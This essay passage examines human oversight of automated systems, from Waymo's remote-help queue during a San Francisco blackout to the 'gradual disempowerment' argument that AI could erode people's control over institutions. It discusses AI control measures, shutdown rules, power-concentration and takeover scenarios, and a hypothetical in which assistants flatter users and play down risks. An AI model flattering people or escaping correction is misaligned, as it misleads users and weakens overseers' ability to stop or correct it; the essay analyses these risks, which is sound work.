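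Longer warnings and regular simulator practice help, but neither is enough when a failure develops within seconds. Bainbridge's rule was that the machine must respond to such failures by itself. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the system. Waymo's cars partly follow this rule, since they never ask a passenger to take the wheel. A car that is unsure what to do can stop and ask a remote helper, so the company needs enough helpers to answer these requests.

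### Too few helpers

A fallback is the person or system that takes over when a machine cannot continue. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights were out.

The cars could recognise dead traffic lights and treat them as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dead lights that day. But they sometimes asked a remote helper to confirm it was safe to go, a precaution dating from the company's early deployment. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that these requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 p.m. Helpers fell behind, and some cars waited at the intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55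 p.m.

According to the filing, 829 cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, although some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. It also reports that staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

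Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The evidence mostly supports that view, though the cars' requests for confirmation were also part of their design.

A simple example shows how quickly a fallback can be overwhelmed. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 40 helpers, and each request takes two minutes. If each car asks for help once every two hours, there are 500 requests an hour, which keep about 17 helpers busy. If a power cut raises the rate to six requests per car per hour, there are 6,000 requests an hour and the company needs 200 helpers. (The true number is nearer 170, because a car that is waiting for help cannot send another request.)

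The 40 helpers can answer only 1,200 requests an hour. Each moving car makes six requests an hour, so cars keep stopping until only 200 are still moving. The other 800 are standing still, and each request takes about 40 minutes, including the wait. About half of the fleet has stopped within the first ten minutes, so a manager who takes an hour to react is far too late.

| Change made during the power cut | Cars stopped, out of 1,000 |
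|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| Twice as many helpers | 600 |
| Requests take half as long | 600 |
| Cars ask half as often | 600 |
| Cars ask only 1.2 times an hour | About 40, with a short queue |

Reducing the number of requests with a software update is much easier than finding 130 trained helpers on a Saturday evening. Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark an area as without power, so that cars there send fewer requests. If neither works, the company has to take cars off the road. In the example, 40 helpers can support only about 240 cars without a queue.

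As of February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). This may be plenty on a normal day, when cars need help at different times. In a power cut, hundreds of cars need help at once, and a staffing plan based on average demand doesn't allow for this. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so helpers may need to free them in a particular order.

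Regulators could require each company to show how many requests for remote help it can handle in its worst hour, and to rehearse that hour. Regulators have little information now. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote helpers to cars, SFCTA reports, although the company had published both numbers two weeks earlier. Senator Ed Markey's office questioned seven companies and argues that cars with nobody behind the wheel need stricter standards for remote help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate.

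A fix for one kind of emergency may not work for another. Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A more general safeguard would be a car that can leave the traffic lane and park on its own whenever the queue for human help is long.

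### Blame for a decision somebody else shaped

When a human-machine team fails, people often blame the human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator with little control over an automated system protects the system and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

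In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone and could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the known risk of complacency. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame, but Uber had designed a watching job that was almost impossible to do, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

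The role of AI in a 2026 air strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is still in dispute. The strike killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press accounts citing American officials blame the deaths at the school on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

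Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

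These accounts could all be true. Software can work as designed on outdated information, and an officer can make the final decision with no way to know the information is old. The speed of the campaign doesn't show how carefully people checked the targets. Seven officers working around the clock could spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, but outsiders don't know how many reviewers there were or how long they took.

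Investigators could settle much of this with records of what the person saw, how long they had, whether they could consult another source, and how often reviewers rejected a target. If reviewers almost never rejected one and had no independent information, the human decision was a formality, and most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the process. Any organisation that relies on human approval should keep these records from the start, because they also show whether the approval helps.

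### Withdrawing a check in stages

A manager can reduce checking in stages. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes how the oversight loosens. The last column of the table suggests evidence that each stage should produce and is not part of Utah's rules.

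| Patients | What the doctor does | Evidence needed to loosen the check, or keep it loose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | Doctors who choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice rarely find a serious error, and they catch most planted errors |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | Follow-up finds no more harm than among similar patients of human doctors |
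| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | The error rate stays low, including among unusual patients and after software updates |

Choosing a number of patients only sets a timetable unless somebody also sets a standard for the results. If 100 patients pass without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, because the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients. After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit is 0.6%, and ruling out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without one. Such modest evidence can be enough for this pilot because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, but it would be far too little for strong painkillers.

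The first stage produces useful evidence only if the doctors are paying attention. If they reject 3 of the first 100 prescriptions but catch only 60% of planted errors, the AI probably made about five errors. A doctor who approves everything would give the AI a perfect record, and the company would move to the next stage because of it.

If a doctor reviews prescriptions only afterwards, the patient may already be using the medicine. Reviewing afterwards is therefore suitable when a mistake develops slowly and a doctor can reverse it. The weekly sample has to be large enough for the doctor to notice if the AI gets worse. If 2% of prescriptions are wrong and the doctor checks 20 a week, the doctor has only a one in three chance of seeing an error in any given week. Sampling more heavily from unusual cases would help.

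The rules should also say when to bring the check back. A serious injury, a rise in errors or a new version of the model should return the system to an earlier stage. This is possible only if the company still employs doctors who can do the work, which is another reason to keep them in practice.

### When a human check adds risk

Some checks do more harm than good even at the first stage. A checker can overrule correct answers, as the earlier calculation for a single checker showed. Checking can also take attention that a person needs for something else. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

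Checking also causes delays, which can grow within minutes and make a worthwhile check dangerous. Suppose a driverless car would make a dangerous mistake at 1 in 10,000 dead traffic lights, and a remote helper catches half of these mistakes. Helpers then have to answer 20,000 requests to prevent one mistake. If each answer takes ten seconds, the cars spend about 56 hours standing at intersections for each mistake prevented, which might be acceptable. If each answer takes 40 minutes, as in the power cut example, they spend more than 13,000 hours blocking traffic, including ambulances.

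A check is therefore worth keeping when it prevents more harm than it causes through delay, distraction and wrong corrections. The harm it prevents is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people catch and by the damage a typical error does. Most organisations know how often people approve the machine's work, but far fewer know what share of its errors those people catch. Without knowing that share, they cannot tell whether removing the person would make the system more or less dangerous.

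## How a shrinking human share affects control over institutions

The checks discussed so far apply to single decisions, such as a prescription or a command. People also have looser control over whole institutions, because firms and governments need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that control could weaken even if every AI system works as intended.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

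Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument in six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
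3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The drift spreads from one system to another. A firm that profits from automation can spend the money on lobbying for laws that favour more of it.
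6. If all these systems drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument does not need any AI system to rebel or seek power.

Taxes are one example of how the third step could work. Suppose a government gets $80 billion a year from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on AI companies. Over ten years, wage taxes halve and taxes on AI companies quadruple. The government now collects $120 billion, more than before, but only a third of that comes from people's work. It therefore has less to lose if workers are unhealthy, badly educated or angry.

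Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get much of their revenue from oil or other resources and depend little on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs and subsidies. Saudis and Omanis do, however, have little say over their rulers. Norway remained a democracy after finding oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions and still taxes wages heavily. The comparison is therefore better support for acting early than for the idea that citizens will inevitably lose influence.

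Governments also need people to enforce their orders. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but automated weapons might remove that worry. The law could also become harder to influence. If AI systems draft, interpret and apply laws, the rules may become too complicated for anyone to follow or challenge without AI.

### Losing influence before losing the work

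Cotra's *H*, the share of output that would be lost if people stopped working, also measures how much damage a strike would do. While *H* is 100%, as on the parcel line described earlier, workers can bargain hard even if robots do most of the work. Their bargaining power starts to fall at adequacy, when machines alone can produce something, and is gone by supremacy, when output would rise without people.

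Employers often keep people they could do without, so workers can lose bargaining power while still doing much of the work. By year 5, the insurance office described earlier would have lost little if its adjusters had walked out. A forecaster who tracks only the human share of work would therefore conclude that people lost influence later than they did.

The last people with bargaining power will be those whose work AI cannot do, such as repairing machines in chip factories. They could use that power to help everyone, or only to raise their own pay.

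The change may go unnoticed because the usual warning signs would be missing. Output and tax revenue would be rising, elections would go ahead as normal, and officials would still sign decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence. Each handover to AI could also be sensible on its own, since a hospital or ministry that uses a better system gets better decisions.

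*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how handing some decisions to AI can lead to handing over more. Public debate looks slow and quarrelsome, so institutions delegate more to AI. People then get less practice at making decisions, which makes further delegation look more reasonable, until people can no longer challenge the result. The evidence on skill loss in medicine is too limited to show that this loss of ability happens to individual doctors, let alone to parliaments.

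Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, worries about a more practical kind of lock-in. AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable, which limits the danger of a sudden takeover for now, but most ways of making them reliable involve rebuilding human work around them. AT&T similarly redesigned its telephone numbers and exchanges around the automatic switch, and could not easily have gone back to operators afterward.

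### Ownership, votes and law

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that income from AI would then go to the people who own the AI. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied systems could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Retired people already live on savings and pensions, and the law protects their property even though they no longer work.

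However, most people own too little for this to help them. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that wealthier people hold a disproportionate share of stocks, that most Americans own few or none directly, and that institutional investors and proxy advisers have much of the voting power. Retired people are also protected partly because today's workers vote with their own retirement in mind.

Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that even owners can lose power, because those who contribute nothing and do not understand the business depend on whoever runs it. Landed aristocrats once held most of Europe's wealth, but they lost their dominance as industry created new fortunes they did not control. Many stayed rich for generations, though, so this example shows a loss of power more clearly than a loss of comfort.

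The right to vote does not depend on work either, and many countries gave it to people without paid jobs. That legal right could last indefinitely, but it is useful only if officials carry out the result and voters can find out what the government is doing. Governments have respected votes partly because ignoring them risked strikes, unpaid taxes and mutiny. The central uncertainty in the argument is how much of that respect would survive on habit and law alone. There is little historical evidence on this, because no state has ever been able to run without its people.

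*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also doubts that everyone would lose power. The leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies are a small group who could negotiate with each other. Truthful AI systems that did what these leaders wanted would warn them if they were losing control. The post guesses that all humans losing power after developers have solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

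This objection is convincing about the leaders, but if firms and states stop needing most people, it matters little to those people whether machines or a few dozen executives and officials hold the remaining power. Concentration of power is the more plausible version of the danger, and it follows from the first five steps of the argument without the sixth.

The post then makes the strongest case it can for the full version. In this scenario, about 20 AI companies compete, and customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. People who distrust these assistants use AI less, so they earn less and their share of wealth shrinks. The scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for many years. The post argues that this is unlikely to last, because millions of AI systems could be working on alignment in the meantime.

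Another objection is that people will fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only feedback that makes the problem worse, and for describing a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects protest and political conflict, possibly before the technology arrives, because people react to what they think is coming. The warning has spread beyond specialists, and CBS News covered it in October 2026 in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

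The railway firemen described earlier support Jedlička's claim, since their union resisted for 35 years. But they kept their jobs in the cab while having little influence over how railways used diesels, so opposition can save jobs and still fail to preserve people's control. People would also have to resist while they can still back their opposition with strikes and votes. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends leaving much of the work until the problems become visible, which is reasonable for problems that people can reverse but risky for those that weaken their ability to respond.

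### Human–AI teams as a danger and as a chance

People may also use the mixed phase to gain power themselves. In *Cyborg Takeover*, a post they label "paranoid speculation", Soundar and alkjash (2026) argue that people who think closely with AI will probably reach dangerous levels of capability before AI alone does. If they are right, safety measures designed for AI alone would not be enough. For example, a developer can train a model not to seek power, but an ambitious user can split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. Soundar and alkjash add that human-AI teams might keep improving even during a pause in AI research, since more people would adopt AI and the interfaces would get better.

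Their main example is the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge announced the proof in November 2026 after working with Anthropic's Claude. Soundar and alkjash had expected OpenAI to find a proof first. OpenAI had a professional mathematics team and the best earlier result, and one website credited ChatGPT with about four times as many proofs as Claude.

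Alpöge's account of working with Claude, which Borretti quotes at length in *Re: Riemann* (2026), describes more exactly who did what. Alpöge had the two of them combine two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and then found the right situation to apply them to. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The person supplied direction and the AI did most of the final work, much as Tilloy described in physics.

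This is weak evidence that teams are more capable than AI alone. Nobody tested Claude on the same problem, with the same budget, without Alpöge. OpenAI's mathematicians presumably work with its models too, so one team may have beaten another. Seizing power also takes money, allies and control of physical equipment, which a mathematician does not need. The more modest claim, that a few people with excellent AI could do more harm than either could separately, is plausible and doesn't depend on the Riemann example.

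*Cyborg Periods*, which Kulveit co-wrote two years before *Gradual Disempowerment*, presented the same power mainly as an opportunity. Teams can do more than people could before, and they can see more clearly what very advanced AI will be like. Kulveit and Hadshar therefore expected the most important work on preventing a catastrophe, and the key decisions about deployment, to happen while teams were ahead. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course. Kulveit and Hadshar also recognised that teams could widen inequalities of power or speed up dangerous work.

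The result could depend on which fields AI transforms first. Kulveit and Hadshar suggested it would help if alignment research sped up before AI research in general, or if tools for negotiation and cooperation improved before tools for gaining power. They doubted that anyone could predict the order, so they put more weight on being able to correct course. They also recommended practising with teams early, in fields where automation was already advanced.

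Researchers' best chance to influence how AI develops may be brief, because under the forecasts above, the mixed phase ends decades sooner at leading AI companies than in hospitals or on roads. That chance could end while governments are still staffed mostly by people.

### Whether to prolong the mixed phase

One way to keep human control is to prolong the mixed phase, which could mean slowing AI development or requiring people to keep doing part of the work. Another is to make AI accept human correction, however much of the work it does. Two companies have adopted or drafted rules of this kind.

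*Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its general-access Claude models, tells them to prioritize safety. This mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic wants this because a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone knowing, including the model. Past seizures of power also needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures, as some of those people would have.

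Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for AI puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can only complete it by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

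Human control can be worth keeping even if AI's values are probably good. Suppose control loses 2 units of value through delays and missed opportunities when the AI's values are good, and prevents a loss of 100 units when they are bad. Control is then worth keeping if the chance of bad values is above about 2%, because 0.02 × 100 is about the same as 0.98 × 2. If people would notice and stop only a tenth of the harm, the chance has to be above about 17%. The case for control therefore depends at least as much on how well the control works as on how far people trust the AI.

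Competition could make rules that preserve human control stop working. Kulveit and colleagues discuss rules that would require human oversight of important decisions or limit what AI may own, but they regard them as stopgaps. Following the rules costs money, so a firm or country that ignores them gains an advantage. Firms may also comply without real oversight by employing somebody to approve everything, much as Claude Code's users approved nearly every command.

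The speed of this effect would depend on the size of the competitive advantage. Suppose half of an industry keeps people in charge of decisions and grows by 15% a year, while the other half hands decisions to AI and grows by 20%. On the substitution curve, the human-run firms fall from half of the industry to a tenth in about 52 years. If the AI-run firms grow by 35% instead, the same decline takes about 14 years. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rightly objects that people who make this argument rarely say how strong the pressure is. Managers may also copy their fastest-growing rivals long before their own firms lose the market.

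A law that applies to every firm removes most of the disadvantage within a country, as the Safety Appliance Act did for railways. Rival countries are harder to bind, but because few of them lead in AI, an agreement is easier to reach.

Delaying automation can also lead to deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars would halve that number, keeping people at the wheel for a year longer than necessary would lead to about 20,000 more deaths and do almost nothing to preserve anyone's influence over the government. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent. That may be true, but nobody can yet verify that an AI system is well aligned.

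The case for prolonging the mixed phase is therefore strongest for armies, police, courts, elections and AI research, where a mistake could leave people unable to correct it. The case is weak for driving and reading medical scans, where people can measure the harm and change the rules later.

### Measuring control

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, its part in major company decisions, and the complexity of laws, which is a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. These figures show how much AI does, but a government could use AI for nearly everything and still be able to switch it off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* comes closer to measuring control with a scale for effective human influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), but the scale is only a conceptual shorthand. An institution could assess its control more practically by testing whether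 people can stop the AI system, replace it or manage without it.

| Ability | Test | Sign that people are losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | Order an unannounced shutdown and time it | Nobody knows who may give the order, or staff quietly restart the system |
| Replace it | Move a tenth of the work to another supplier's model | The move takes longer each year, or every supplier's model has the same fault |
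| Manage without it | Switch it off for a day and count the work that staff complete | The backlog grows with each drill |
| Change its decisions | Follow up the cases in which a person overruled it | Managers reverse the person, or penalise them for the delay |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed the first of these abilities, saying that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). This ability is of little use, though, if the institution can't function once the model is stopped.

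Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a week. In this year's drill, staff working without AI can decide 6,000 a week, so a four-week shutdown would leave a backlog of 16,000. Five years later, they can decide only 500 a week, and the same shutdown would leave a backlog of 38,000. The minister still has the legal power to stop the system, but using it would now mean that almost no claimants get a decision for a month.

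The drill measures Cotra's *M*, the share of output lost without machines, which has risen from 40% to 95%. People have least control when *H* is near zero and *M* is near 100%. A high *M* is not alarming by itself. Farming has one, but farmers still decide which fields to plough. An office should therefore set a lower limit on *M* for decisions than for routine processing, and hire or train staff when *M* exceeds that limit in a drill.
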